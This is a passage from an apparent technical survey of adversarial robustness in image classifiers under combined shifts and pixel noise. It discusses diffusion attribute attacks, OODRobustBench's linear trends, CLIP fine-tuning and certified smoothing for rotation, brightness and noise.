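Diffusion models now make more realistic pictures than the editors above. They start from random noise and remove it in many steps until an image appears. In *SemDiff*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use one to attack classifiers by changing named attributes. For each attribute, they train a small network that alters the diffusion model's deepest layer, guided by pairs of phrases such as "face" and "smiling face". They then tune the weights of several attributes together, penalizing large weights, until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

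In one of their examples, a gender classifier's prediction changes from female to male after five small adjustments. The largest, with a weight of −0.28, reduces the smile. The others strengthen the jawline (+0.13), make the eyes less big and round (−0.10), make the face less soft (−0.03) and thicken the eyebrows (+0.01). Spreading the change over several attributes avoids a single conspicuous edit.

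The attack by Dai and colleagues has a serious label problem as a robustness test, because they deliberately choose attributes related to the class. To make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, they add cat-like fur, pointed cat ears and a short snout. A second classifier is supposed to keep the picture looking like a dog, but enough of these changes would make it a cat. The attack also starts from generated pictures instead of photographs and adds no l_p noise at the end.

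Other recent work mostly uses diffusion edits in place of pixel noise. Wang (2026), in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, presents realistic edits as a better way to audit a classifier than synthetic noise. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that convert a photograph into a diffusion model's internal representation, then adjust that representation to raise the classifier's loss. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) comes closest to a joint design, because it searches a generative model's latent space with a soft limit on pixel changes. But the limit covers all changes to the image together, and the attack doesn't target a named attribute, so it can't separate the effect of a smile from the effect of noise.

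Better image quality hasn't removed the side effects either. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that current diffusion methods often introduce unwanted colour shifts, distorted shapes and spurious attributes. The face editor *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) still needs one training loss to preserve the rest of the face and another to produce the requested change.

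A tester could add PGD noise to the output of any of these editors. The difficulty is computing time, since each new smile value may require another full run of the diffusion model and another noise attack on the result. *AttDiff-GAN* reduces the editing time by training on internal features instead of running all the denoising steps.

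## Noise added to images that have already shifted: OODRobustBench, 2023 to 2024

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker chose the rotation, tint or smile as well as the noise. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the attacker choose only the noise. They tested 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, by adding worst-case noise to images from datasets that had already shifted.

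This is a composed test with a sampled shift, and it avoids two difficulties of the smile attack. The tester doesn't have to search for the worst shift, and datasets of real pictures don't involve an image editor that might accidentally change the correct label. But an average over shifts can hide a damaging one.

### What the benchmark attacks

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are the corruptions of ImageNet-C, such as fog and blur, applied to either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at five severities. The other eight are alternative image collections, four for each dataset. For ImageNet they are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A (photographs selected because an ordinary network misclassified them) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). Each model is therefore tested on 4 + 15 × 5 = 79 shifted test sets. The noise budgets are the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for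 ImageNet, with an l_2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 models trained against l_2 noise.

These 79 tests use joint perturbations. The benchmark also has six "threat shifts", which apply unfamiliar attacks to the original test images instead. Two are l_p attacks with a larger budget or a different norm. The others recolour the image, warp it slightly, or limit the change by a measure of perceptual similarity. Adding one ordinary noise test on the original images gives 86 evaluations per model and 60,716 in all, about 92% of them joint.

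Li and colleagues compute a single score for dataset shift by averaging the scores on the corruptions, averaging the scores on the four alternative collections, and taking the mean of the two averages. Each alternative collection therefore counts almost as much as four corruptions.

OODRobustBench used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, because running AutoAttack on 80 test sets per model would have taken too long. On the original images, the two attacks generally gave results within half a point of each other for public models. Li and colleagues tested the two exceptions with a stronger version of MM5. However, Rowe and colleagues' tests on rotated digits showed that attacks with similar results on original images may not have similar results on shifted ones.

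### How far robust accuracy falls

On average, moving from original to shifted images lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against l_∞ noise, 20 points for those trained against l_2 noise, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The loss depended heavily on the type of shift. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against l_∞ noise, it averaged 9 points with Gaussian noise, 30 with fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on CIFAR-10-R, a set of renditions like ImageNet-R.

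The table gives results for individual models under l_∞ noise. "Shifted" is the benchmark's combined score for dataset shift.

| Model | Clean, original | Clean, shifted | Noise, original | Noise, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: BDM, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10: HAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10: TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
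| CIFAR-10: FBF, PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| ImageNet: Swin-L | 78.9% | 45.8% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| ImageNet: ViT-B | 73.0% | 42.4% | 48.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet: XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 38.1% | 47.9% | 15.8% |

Much of the fall in robust accuracy would happen without any attacker. When the images shift, Swin-L loses 36 points of robust accuracy, but it also loses 33 points of clean accuracy. A fairer measure of the noise's effect is the share of correctly classified images that it makes the model misclassify. For Swin-L, this share rises from 24% on original images to 49% on shifted ones. For BDM, the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the table, it rises from 24% to 42%. The share about doubles under the same noise budget, probably because many of the shifted images that the model still classifies correctly are closer to the decision boundary.

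These figures don't give a union-composition gap. ObjectNet and the other alternative collections contain different photographs from the original test set, so a tester can't check whether the classifier still labels a given image correctly under the shift alone and under the noise alone. The corrupted images have originals, so a tester who recorded the result for each image could calculate the gap for fog or blur.

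### A straight line from original to shifted images

The main finding is that robust accuracy on original images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones. Li and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its original score on the horizontal axis and its shifted score on the vertical axis, and fitted a line by linear regression:

$$R_{\text{shifted}}(f)\approx a+b\,R_{\text{original}}(f)$$

For CIFAR-10 models trained against l_∞ noise, the slope b is 0.71 and the intercept a is −5.23, with both scores in percent. The line explains 99% of the variation in the models' shifted scores (R² = 0.99). For ImageNet, the slope is 0.49, the intercept is −5.77 and R² is 0.96.

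Swin-L shows how well this can work. Its robust accuracy on original ImageNet is 59.82%, so the line predicts

$$0.49\times 59.82-5.77=23.5\%,$$

and the measured value is 23.6%. The line also gives a forecast for newer models. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader as of April 2026 has 73.71% robust accuracy, which corresponds to 0.71 × 73.71 − 5.23 = 47.1% on shifted images. If the line holds for this model, it will misclassify more than half of the shifted images under noise.

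Croce and colleagues had already seen a linear relation, but only for three CIFAR-10 shifts and 39 models with similar architectures. Researchers also knew that clean accuracy on original images predicts clean accuracy on many shifted datasets. The OODRobustBench website argues that the result for robustness doesn't follow from this, because clean accuracy and robustness usually trade off against each other. This argument is convincing for CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy on original images explains only 12% of the variation in shifted robustness among the l_∞ models, but less so for ImageNet, where clean accuracy explains 75%.

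Each shift also has its own line. The table shows five of the lines for ImageNet, and its last column extends each one to a model with perfect robust accuracy on original images.

| Shifted images | Slope | Intercept | R² | Prediction for Swin-L | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.82 | −4.10 | 0.99 | 45% | 78% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | −7.97 | 0.95 | 26% | 49% |
| ObjectNet | 0.30 | −6.36 | 0.90 | 12% | 24% |
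| Fog | 0.12 | −3.55 | 0.83 | 4% | 8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.023 | −0.74 | 0.65 | 1% | 2% |

A 10-point gain on the original ImageNet corresponds to a gain of about 8 points on ImageNetV2 but only about 1 point in fog. On ImageNet-A, nearly every model has close to zero accuracy under attack, so there is little variation for a linear fit to explain.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress on original images brings diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most when the images shift. BDM does lose more points than FBF, the weakest CIFAR-10 model in the earlier table (26 against 18), but it loses a smaller share, keeping 63% of its original robust accuracy while FBF keeps 58%. Both results follow from a straight line with a slope below 1 and a negative intercept. On such a line, every extra point on original images adds the same amount on shifted ones, so neither result means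 that the gains shrink as models improve.

### The predicted ceiling

Li and colleagues extend the combined lines to 100% to get what they call the upper limit for existing methods: 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 for l_∞ noise, 71% for l_2 noise and 43% on shifted ImageNet. They therefore argue that existing methods are unlikely to become reliable on shifted data, however well they do on the original test set.

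I trust the slopes more than the limits. The best ImageNet model in the study had about 60% robust accuracy on original images, so the 43% figure depends on extending the line 40 points beyond any model tested. The line also reflects only the methods that existed at the time, and a new method could depart from it. The slope of 0.49 is better supported because it comes from existing models, but it is still discouraging. At that rate, the ImageNet leader would need to gain about 20 points on original images to gain 10 on shifted ones.

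### Where the line fails

HAT, a training method from 2022, is the clearest exception. The line predicts 38.0% on shifted CIFAR-10 for the HAT network in the table, but its measured score is 35.1%. Random noise accounts for nearly all of this 2.9-point shortfall. When the test images already contained Gaussian noise, the network's robust accuracy fell by 46 points, to about 15%, while the average model lost 9. It fell by 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. For each of these three corruptions, the network scored 24 to 31 points below what that corruption's own line predicts, which lowers its combined score by about 2.7 points.

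Three other HAT networks on RobustBench did not have this problem, so the method may not be the cause. Li and colleagues also saw such collapses consistently in models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two ways of varying the training images, and suggest that some image operation used by both could be responsible. The combined score would barely reflect these collapses, because three noise corruptions make up only a tenth of it.

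The fit also depends on which models are included. Li and colleagues trained about 520 of the 706 models themselves, using 20 network designs but only four closely related training methods. When the fit uses only published models, whose training methods vary much more, R² on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.86 to 0.35 for Gaussian noise and from 0.81 to 0.25 for impulse noise. R² for the combined score remains high, at 0.97. The line therefore predicts average performance over many shifts much better than it predicts how a particular published model will do on noisy images.

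Even on the combined score, models that are about equally robust on the original images can differ noticeably on shifted ones. ViT-B and XCiT-L12 score within half a point of each other on original ImageNet, so the line would predict almost equal scores on shifted images, but ViT-B scores 4.6 points higher.

The relation does not extend to all the attacks in the non-joint part of the benchmark either. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against l_∞ noise, robustness to that noise explains 98% of the variation in robustness to a larger l_∞ budget and 83% for recolouring, but only 10% for small warps. Developers can therefore use a model's robustness to pixel noise to estimate its robustness to the same noise on shifted photographs, but can infer very little about its robustness to warping.

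### Which techniques beat the line

A training technique can raise robustness on shifted images by moving a model along the line, which makes it more robust on original images too, or by lifting it above the line. A model above the line is more robust on shifted images than its robustness on original images predicts. Li and colleagues measure this second effect with Taori and colleagues' effective robustness, using accuracy under adversarial noise instead of clean accuracy.

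In the table, PGD is ordinary adversarial training with l_∞ noise. VR adds a penalty meant to help against unfamiliar attacks, HE changes how the network compares features with classes, MMA adjusts the noise budget for each training image, and AS combines an accurate network with a robust one. The last two columns give effective robustness in points.

| Technique | Noise, original | Noise, shifted | Dataset shift | Unfamiliar attacks |
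|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (CIFAR-10) | 52.42% | 31.55% | −0.61 | −2.84 |
| VR (CIFAR-10) | 49.92% | 31.84% | +1.47 | +6.55 |
| HE (CIFAR-10) | 53.84% | 32.45% | −0.72 | +16.22 |
| MMA (CIFAR-10) | 41.86% | 24.65% | +0.02 | +10.74 |
| AS (CIFAR-10) | 69.50% | 43.32% | −1.03 | +9.41 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 43.62% | 14.13% | −1.26 | −3.47 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | 45.90% | 18.01% | +1.51 | +0.98 |

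The large gains are all in the last column, which covers attacks on original images. On shifted images, HE and AS are slightly below the line. HE still rises from 70th place on original images to 3rd in the benchmark's overall ranking, because that ranking averages dataset shift with unfamiliar attacks. The dataset-shift score is therefore a better basis for choosing a model for joint perturbations.

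VR lifts a model above the line, but compared with PGD training, it gains only 0.3 points of robust accuracy on shifted images and loses 14 points of clean accuracy on original ones. Vision transformers such as ViT-B do better, with almost 3 points more effective robustness than a ResNet.

Extra training data mostly moves models along the trend line. For one WideResNet, adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 from 35.9% to 42.8%, while effective robustness rose by less than half a point. In the 2024 version of the paper, Li and colleagues list extra data among the techniques with limited or no benefit, because it doesn't change the trend. But a user cares about the accuracy itself, so a 7-point gain along the line is more useful than a gain of 1 or 2 points above it.

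### Models that handle shifts but not attacks

Some methods are designed to handle shifted images but not adversarial attacks. When Li and colleagues attacked two of them, CARD-Deck and PLAT, robust accuracy was close to zero.

OpenAI's CLIP model is an example on a much larger scale. It was trained on more than 400 million captioned pictures, and it classifies an image by finding the closest match among phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". It needs no training on the dataset being tested. The breadth of its training data makes it fairly accurate on unusual images but does not protect it against noise. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet and four shifted datasets, including one of sketches. Its clean accuracy was 33.3% on ObjectNet and 65.1% on ImageNet-R. Noise of 1/255, a quarter of OODRobustBench's ImageNet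 budget, lowered these figures to 0.1% and 6.3%.

Developers can make CLIP more robust by continuing its training on attacked images. Xing and colleagues compared two methods. PMG-AFT, an earlier method, uses ImageNet's labelled training images. Their own method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images from the web and keeps CLIP's original task of matching images to captions. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255.

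| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1.14% | 6.32% | 0.09% | 5.08% | 0.12% |
| PMG-AFT | 39.42% | 40.95% | 3.01% | 25.07% | 9.61% |
| AdvFLYP | 31.15% | 42.45% | 4.04% | 25.36% | 10.72% |

AdvFLYP is 8 points less robust than PMG-AFT on ImageNet but slightly more robust on all four shifted datasets, so the two models cannot lie on one rising line. The likely reason is that PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet pictures, while AdvFLYP trained on web pictures, which makes ImageNet itself a shift for AdvFLYP. Clean accuracy fits this explanation, since PMG-AFT is 2 points more accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but less accurate on every shifted dataset. In OODRobustBench, by contrast, each model's original test set comes from the same source as the images it learned to classify.

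Two models are too few to show that the linear relation breaks down. With a slope of about 0.43, as for natural ImageNet shifts, AdvFLYP should have been about 3.6 points worse than PMG-AFT on shifted data, but it was 1 point better on average. This 4.6-point departure from the prediction is about as large as the difference between ViT-B and XCiT-L12, so it could be ordinary scatter.

The PGD attack in this comparison is also weak, so it can greatly overstate robustness. In another part of the study, on 14 other datasets, a defended CLIP model called TGA-ZSR averaged 37.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP lost only 1 to 2 points when Xing and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack, so their PGD scores on shifted images are probably close to what AutoAttack would give.

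The small noise budget is a bigger obstacle to placing these models on the earlier line. At 4/255, the budget used for the ImageNet line, PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP average 2.3% and 4.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 14 datasets. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) also attacks CLIP at 1/255 by default, and its test sets include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and sketches.

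Nobody appears to have refitted the line for vision-language models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports clean and robust accuracy for several CLIP models on 13 datasets, including ImageNet-R and sketches, the kind of data a refit would need. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports 7,200 measurements from 40 pretrained networks, but it tests l_p attacks and corruptions separately. It is therefore still unknown whether the relation holds after large-scale pretraining. Answering that properly would require attacking many models with different training data, all at the same budget.

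Robust training also makes CLIP less accurate on unusual photographs that no one has tampered with. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a robust CLIP model reached 34.2% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-A images, lower than ordinary CLIP. In tests by Xing and colleagues, ordinary CLIP reached 29.7% on these images, compared with 12.3% for PMG-AFT and 13.3% for AdvFLYP.

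## Proofs that cover a transformation and noise together: transformation-specific smoothing, 2021

The robust accuracies reported so far all come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. A certificate is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

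$$R_{\text{certified}}\ \le\ R_{\text{true}}\ \le\ R_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Gradient masking can't inflate the lower bound, because the proof doesn't depend on a search for errors.

In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) certified classifiers against a rotation, a brightness change and l_2 noise applied to the same image. They presented the paper at a security conference in 2021.

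### Proof by majority vote

Exact proofs about neural networks need so much computation that, as of 2019, they worked only for networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by proving something about a vote instead of about the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first tight guarantee for the method, which works as follows:

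1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, drawn afresh for each copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.
4. From the vote count, calculate a share p that the winning label's true share almost certainly exceeds.
5. If p is above one half, no addition to the image with an l_2 length below R can change the winner, where

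$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5, a winning share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't change much. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, so the formula matches the one Ford and colleagues used for linear classifiers, with p as one minus the error rate. For the vote, however, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance for any network.

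The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of the full 255 steps in one pixel value, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixel values.

### Why brightness is easy

A large rotation or brightness change moves an image much further than these radii, so Li and colleagues randomize the transformation's setting. To certify robustness to brightness changes, they brighten or darken each copy of the image by a random amount and take the classifier's most common prediction.

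This works because brightness changes add up. Raising every pixel by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, so if an attacker brightens the picture first, the effect is the same as adding the attacker's change to every random brightness setting. The proof then has to handle only one number instead of thousands of pixel values. If the random brightness has standard deviation σ_b and the winning share is p, no change smaller than σ_bΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. For ImageNet, σ_b was 0.4, so certifying changes of up to 0.4 in either direction requires a winning share of only 84.1%.

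Two Gaussian blurs in a row also equal a single blur, and two translations equal a single translation if mirrored edges fill the empty space. With black edges, whatever moves out of the frame is lost, but a tester can try every whole-pixel offset instead. Changing brightness and contrast together takes an extra step in the proof.

The proof for brightness and contrast assumes no clipping. An ordinary image file can't store anything brighter than white, so brightening a picture can turn a cloudy sky pure white, and darkening it afterward doesn't bring back the clouds. Hsiung and colleagues clipped pixel values in their attack, so these certificates don't cover the pictures it produces. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as additional settings, but they didn't do so in their experiments.

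### Rotation needs sampled angles

Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev had already identified this as the main obstacle to certifying rotations by smoothing. Li and colleagues get around it in four steps:

1. They rotate the picture to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
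2. They smooth each rotated picture with pixel noise, as Cohen and colleagues did, and take the smallest of the N certified radii as R.
3. They calculate M, an upper bound on the l_2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sampled angle.
4. If M is less than R, the proof covers every angle, because each possible rotated picture lies within the certified radius of one they have checked.

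The third step gives a guarantee for the angles between the grid points, which an ordinary grid search does not. It treats the small extra rotation as l_2 noise on a picture that has already passed.

To find M for CIFAR-10, the paper uses 556 sampled angles and measures distances at 200 finer angles in each gap. A limit on how fast the distance can change covers the angles in between. The finer angles don't require running the classifier, so this takes less than two seconds per image. The paper also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the certified classifier gets no information from about 21% of the image's area. This keeps the corners from causing sudden jumps in pixel values.

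### Adding noise to the rotation

Once the rotation error is an l_2 distance, noise is simple to include. If the attacker adds noise of l_2 length r after rotating the picture, the result is at most M + r from the nearest checked picture. For brightness changes of up to b₀ as well, the condition becomes

$$R>\sqrt{(M+r)^2+\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_b}\,b_0\Big)^2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.05, σ_b = 0.2, b₀ = 0.1 and r = 0.05. If M is also 0.05, R has to exceed 0.056 without noise, which requires a winning share of 86.8% at every sampled angle. Adding noise raises the threshold for R to 0.103 and the required share to 98.0%.

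The table gives results on 500 test images from each dataset. "Attacked" is the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the stronger of a random and an adaptive attack.

| Changes allowed | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Brightness ±40%, contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 61.4% | 68.4% |
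| Translation, up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, l_2 noise 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 23.4% | 36.0% |
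| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30%, l_2 noise 0.05 | 51.2% | 61.8% | 22.6% | 35.6% |

Certified accuracy against blur, translation, brightness and contrast together was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet, over narrower ranges. On CIFAR-10, for example, translation was at most 5 pixels, and brightness and contrast changed by at most 10%.

For rotation, brightness and noise on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy on these images lies between the certified 55.2% and the 64.0% measured under attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error in the certificates. An ordinary network scored 0.4% under the same attacks. The upper figure is probably too high, because the attack chose its noise with a single gradient step.

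Adding noise to rotation and brightness lowers certified accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.2 points (one image out of 500) on ImageNet. The difference is probably because the smoothing noise was ten times as strong on ImageNet (σ = 0.5), so a radius of 0.05 uses up far less of the margin. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that also falls when the proof gets harder, so neither drop measures how much harm the noise does, and a tester can't calculate the union-composition gap by subtracting one certified accuracy from another.

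Strong smoothing noise makes images hard to recognise. The ImageNet classifier for rotation, brightness and noise was 45.8% accurate on clean images, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. For rotation alone, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.25 raised clean accuracy from 46.2% to 55.6% but cut certified accuracy from 30.4% to 9.8%. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered both.

The proofs are also slow. Certifying an ImageNet picture against rotation, brightness and noise took an average of 58 minutes on one graphics card. On CIFAR-10, covering noise as well raised the average time from under 3 minutes to almost 9, because the program counts votes until the margin is large enough, and noise requires a larger margin.

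### How small the certified noise is

The l_2 radius of 0.05 is far smaller than the budgets used in attacks. RobustBench's l_∞ budget of 8/255 allows noise with an l_2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, about 35 times the radius. On ImageNet, 4/255 allows 6.09, about 120 times the radius. OODRobustBench's l_2 budget for CIFAR-10 is ten times the radius.

Noise of 0.05 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of one brightness step. Saving a rotated picture in an ordinary file rounds the blended values to whole steps, which typically adds an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues say the noise represents an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely, but a radius of 0.05 is barely large enough to cover even that imprecision.

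They could not have certified much more on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. They drew at most 10,000 noisy copies per angle, and even if the classifier gave every copy the same label, the certified radius would be only about 3σ, or 0.15. Covering the whole l_∞ ball would require a radius of 1.74 plus the rotation error.

So no certificate in the paper covers l_∞ noise of the usual size. The best figure in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* for noise of that size combined with rotation and translation, 35.3% on CIFAR-10, remains an upper bound. The experiments also don't certify rotation and translation together, the combination that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Li and colleagues say their method could in principle handle all their transformations at once, but each additional setting that involves blending pixels multiplies the number of samples needed.

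Transformation-specific smoothing also doesn't cover hue, saturation, or edited facial attributes such as a smile. To certify a classifier against smile edits in the same way, a tester would need a bound on how much the image editor's output can change between two sampled smile values. Even then, the proof couldn't establish that the original label is still correct for the edited face.

### Certificates since 2021

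Nobody appears to have certified rotated photographs with a substantially larger noise budget since then. Most later work certifies more kinds of change, or certifies them faster, without adding noise. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a second network to imitate complicated changes such as zoom blur and pixelation, then derives a certificate from the imitation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certified 49% of ImageNet pictures against translations of up to 56 pixels along each axis, compared with 28% for TSS. For brightness changes of up to 40%, the two methods certified 69% and 68%.

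Other researchers want proofs without the small chance of error that comes from sampling votes. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) need such proofs for networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel over a range of rotation, scaling, shearing or translation, and passes them to a program that checks the network. It runs up to 526 times faster than the earlier tool it builds on, and they report significant results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They state the problem for geometric changes without noise.

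The ranges in this line of work are often much narrower than those of TSS. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) combines rotations of 2 degrees, contrast changes of 10% and brightness changes of 1% on MNIST, and splits these ranges into 64 to 1,000 separate checks per image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests small camera movements one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the method verified 69% of cases when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, but only 7% when it turned sideways by up to 5 degrees. For networks that read traffic signs, the method verified no cases under any movement tested, and many of the checks timed out.

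Certificates for edited attributes are beginning to appear, but they don't include a budget for pixel noise. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies smoothing to an image generator's latent vector and, separately, to a list of concepts that describe the picture. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to represent changes in meaning.

Joint certificates have advanced further for data other than ordinary photographs. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) certifies robustness to a rotation and an l_2 change together for point clouds, which are lists of coordinates on an object's surface. Rotating coordinates requires no interpolation, so it introduces no interpolation error. If the classifier ignores rotation by design, the rotation also does not reduce the certified l_2 radius.

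The closest recent work on mixed attacks, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026), certifies safety filters against an attacker who edits an image's caption and adds l_2 noise to the image. It proves that separate certificates for the two changes don't generally combine into a joint one. The same applies to rotation and noise in TSS, where M and r can each be smaller than R while M + r is larger.

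## How to design a joint test and read its result

Scores from different joint tests mostly aren't comparable. On CIFAR-10, the best network in the experiments by Rowe and colleagues keeps 40.2% accuracy under rotation, translation and noise. The best network from Tsai and colleagues keeps 21.9% under six operations, and transformation-specific smoothing certifies 55.2% under rotation, brightness changes and noise. The attackers in these tests had different shifts, noise budgets and search methods, so the numbers can't be used to rank the three defences.

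The table lists the design choices in all seven studies. Its first row covers the rotation experiments, which were republished in revised form in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017).

| Study | Who sets the shift | Budgets | Order | Search | Datasets | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Attacker, or chance | Both full, but little noise | Shift, then noise | PGD at every grid point | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Accuracy as the noise budget grows |
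| Tramèr and Boneh | Attacker | Split | Noise, then shift (in their code) | Random shifts and splits, with a noise attack on each | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the mixed attack |
| Rowe and colleagues | Attacker | Both full | Shift, then noise | Grid for the worst shift, then noise on that image | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Composed accuracy |
| Tsai and colleagues | Attacker | All full | Attacker chooses | Gradient steps, one operation at a time | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, SVHN | Accuracy under all six operations |
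| Gao and colleagues | Attacker | Both full | Edit, then noise | Gradient steps with a learned noise generator | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CelebA, SICAPv2 | Accuracy under the joint attack |
| OODRobustBench | Real data or preset corruptions | Full noise | Shift, then noise | Noise attack only | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Mean robust accuracy over many shifts |
| Transformation-specific smoothing | Attacker | Both full, but very little noise | Shift, then noise | None (a proof) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Certified accuracy, a lower bound |

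The choice between a worst-case and a sampled shift should depend on whether the attacker controls the shift. Suppose a bank checks customers' identities from uploaded photographs. A fraudster who can retake the picture at any angle and then edit the file controls both the shift and the noise, so the bank needs a worst-case shift. A sampled shift fits better if the fraudster has only a few stolen photographs and cannot choose the pose or lighting. The bank should then draw its test shifts from photographs like the stolen ones, because the score is an average and depends on which shifts are sampled.

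Only Tramèr and Boneh, and Rowe and colleagues, also report a union test on the same networks. Without a union test, a low joint score could just mean that the noise or the shift alone caused most of the errors.

### The overlap bound

A tester without a union score can still work out a minimum for it. Let A be the set of images that the classifier gets right under the worst shift alone, and B the set it gets right under the worst noise alone. The union score is the share of images in both A and B.

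Every image in A or B is also correct when clean, since the attacker is free to leave the picture as it is. Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 clean images right, 77 under the shift and 55 under the noise. The shift breaks 8 images and the noise breaks 30. Even if these are 38 different images, 47 survive both attacks, and any that fail under both raise that number. In general,

$$R_{\text{union}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{shift}}+R_{\text{noise}}-R_{\text{clean}} .$$

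If the composed score is lower than this bound, some images must survive each change alone and fail under both.

The union-trained CIFAR-10 network of Rowe and colleagues, for example, has 84.7% accuracy on clean images, 77.4% under rotation and translation, and 54.8% under noise. It must therefore classify at least 47.4% of images correctly under both attacks applied separately, and the measured share, the union score, is 53.7%. Accuracy falls to 20.4% when the attacks are composed, so the union-composition gap is 33.2 points.

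The table shows the same calculation for four of their networks, using the PGD results for β = 6. The last column gives the gap as a share of the union score.

| Trained on | Overlap bound | Union | Composed | Gap (points) | Share of union survivors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 47.4% | 53.7% | 20.4% | 33.2 | 62% |
| TRADES-All | 46.4% | 53.5% | 40.2% | 13.3 | 25% |
| Composition | 29.7% | 42.8% | 23.7% | 19.1 | 45% |
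| Noise | None | 11.2% | 4.5% | 6.7 | 60% |

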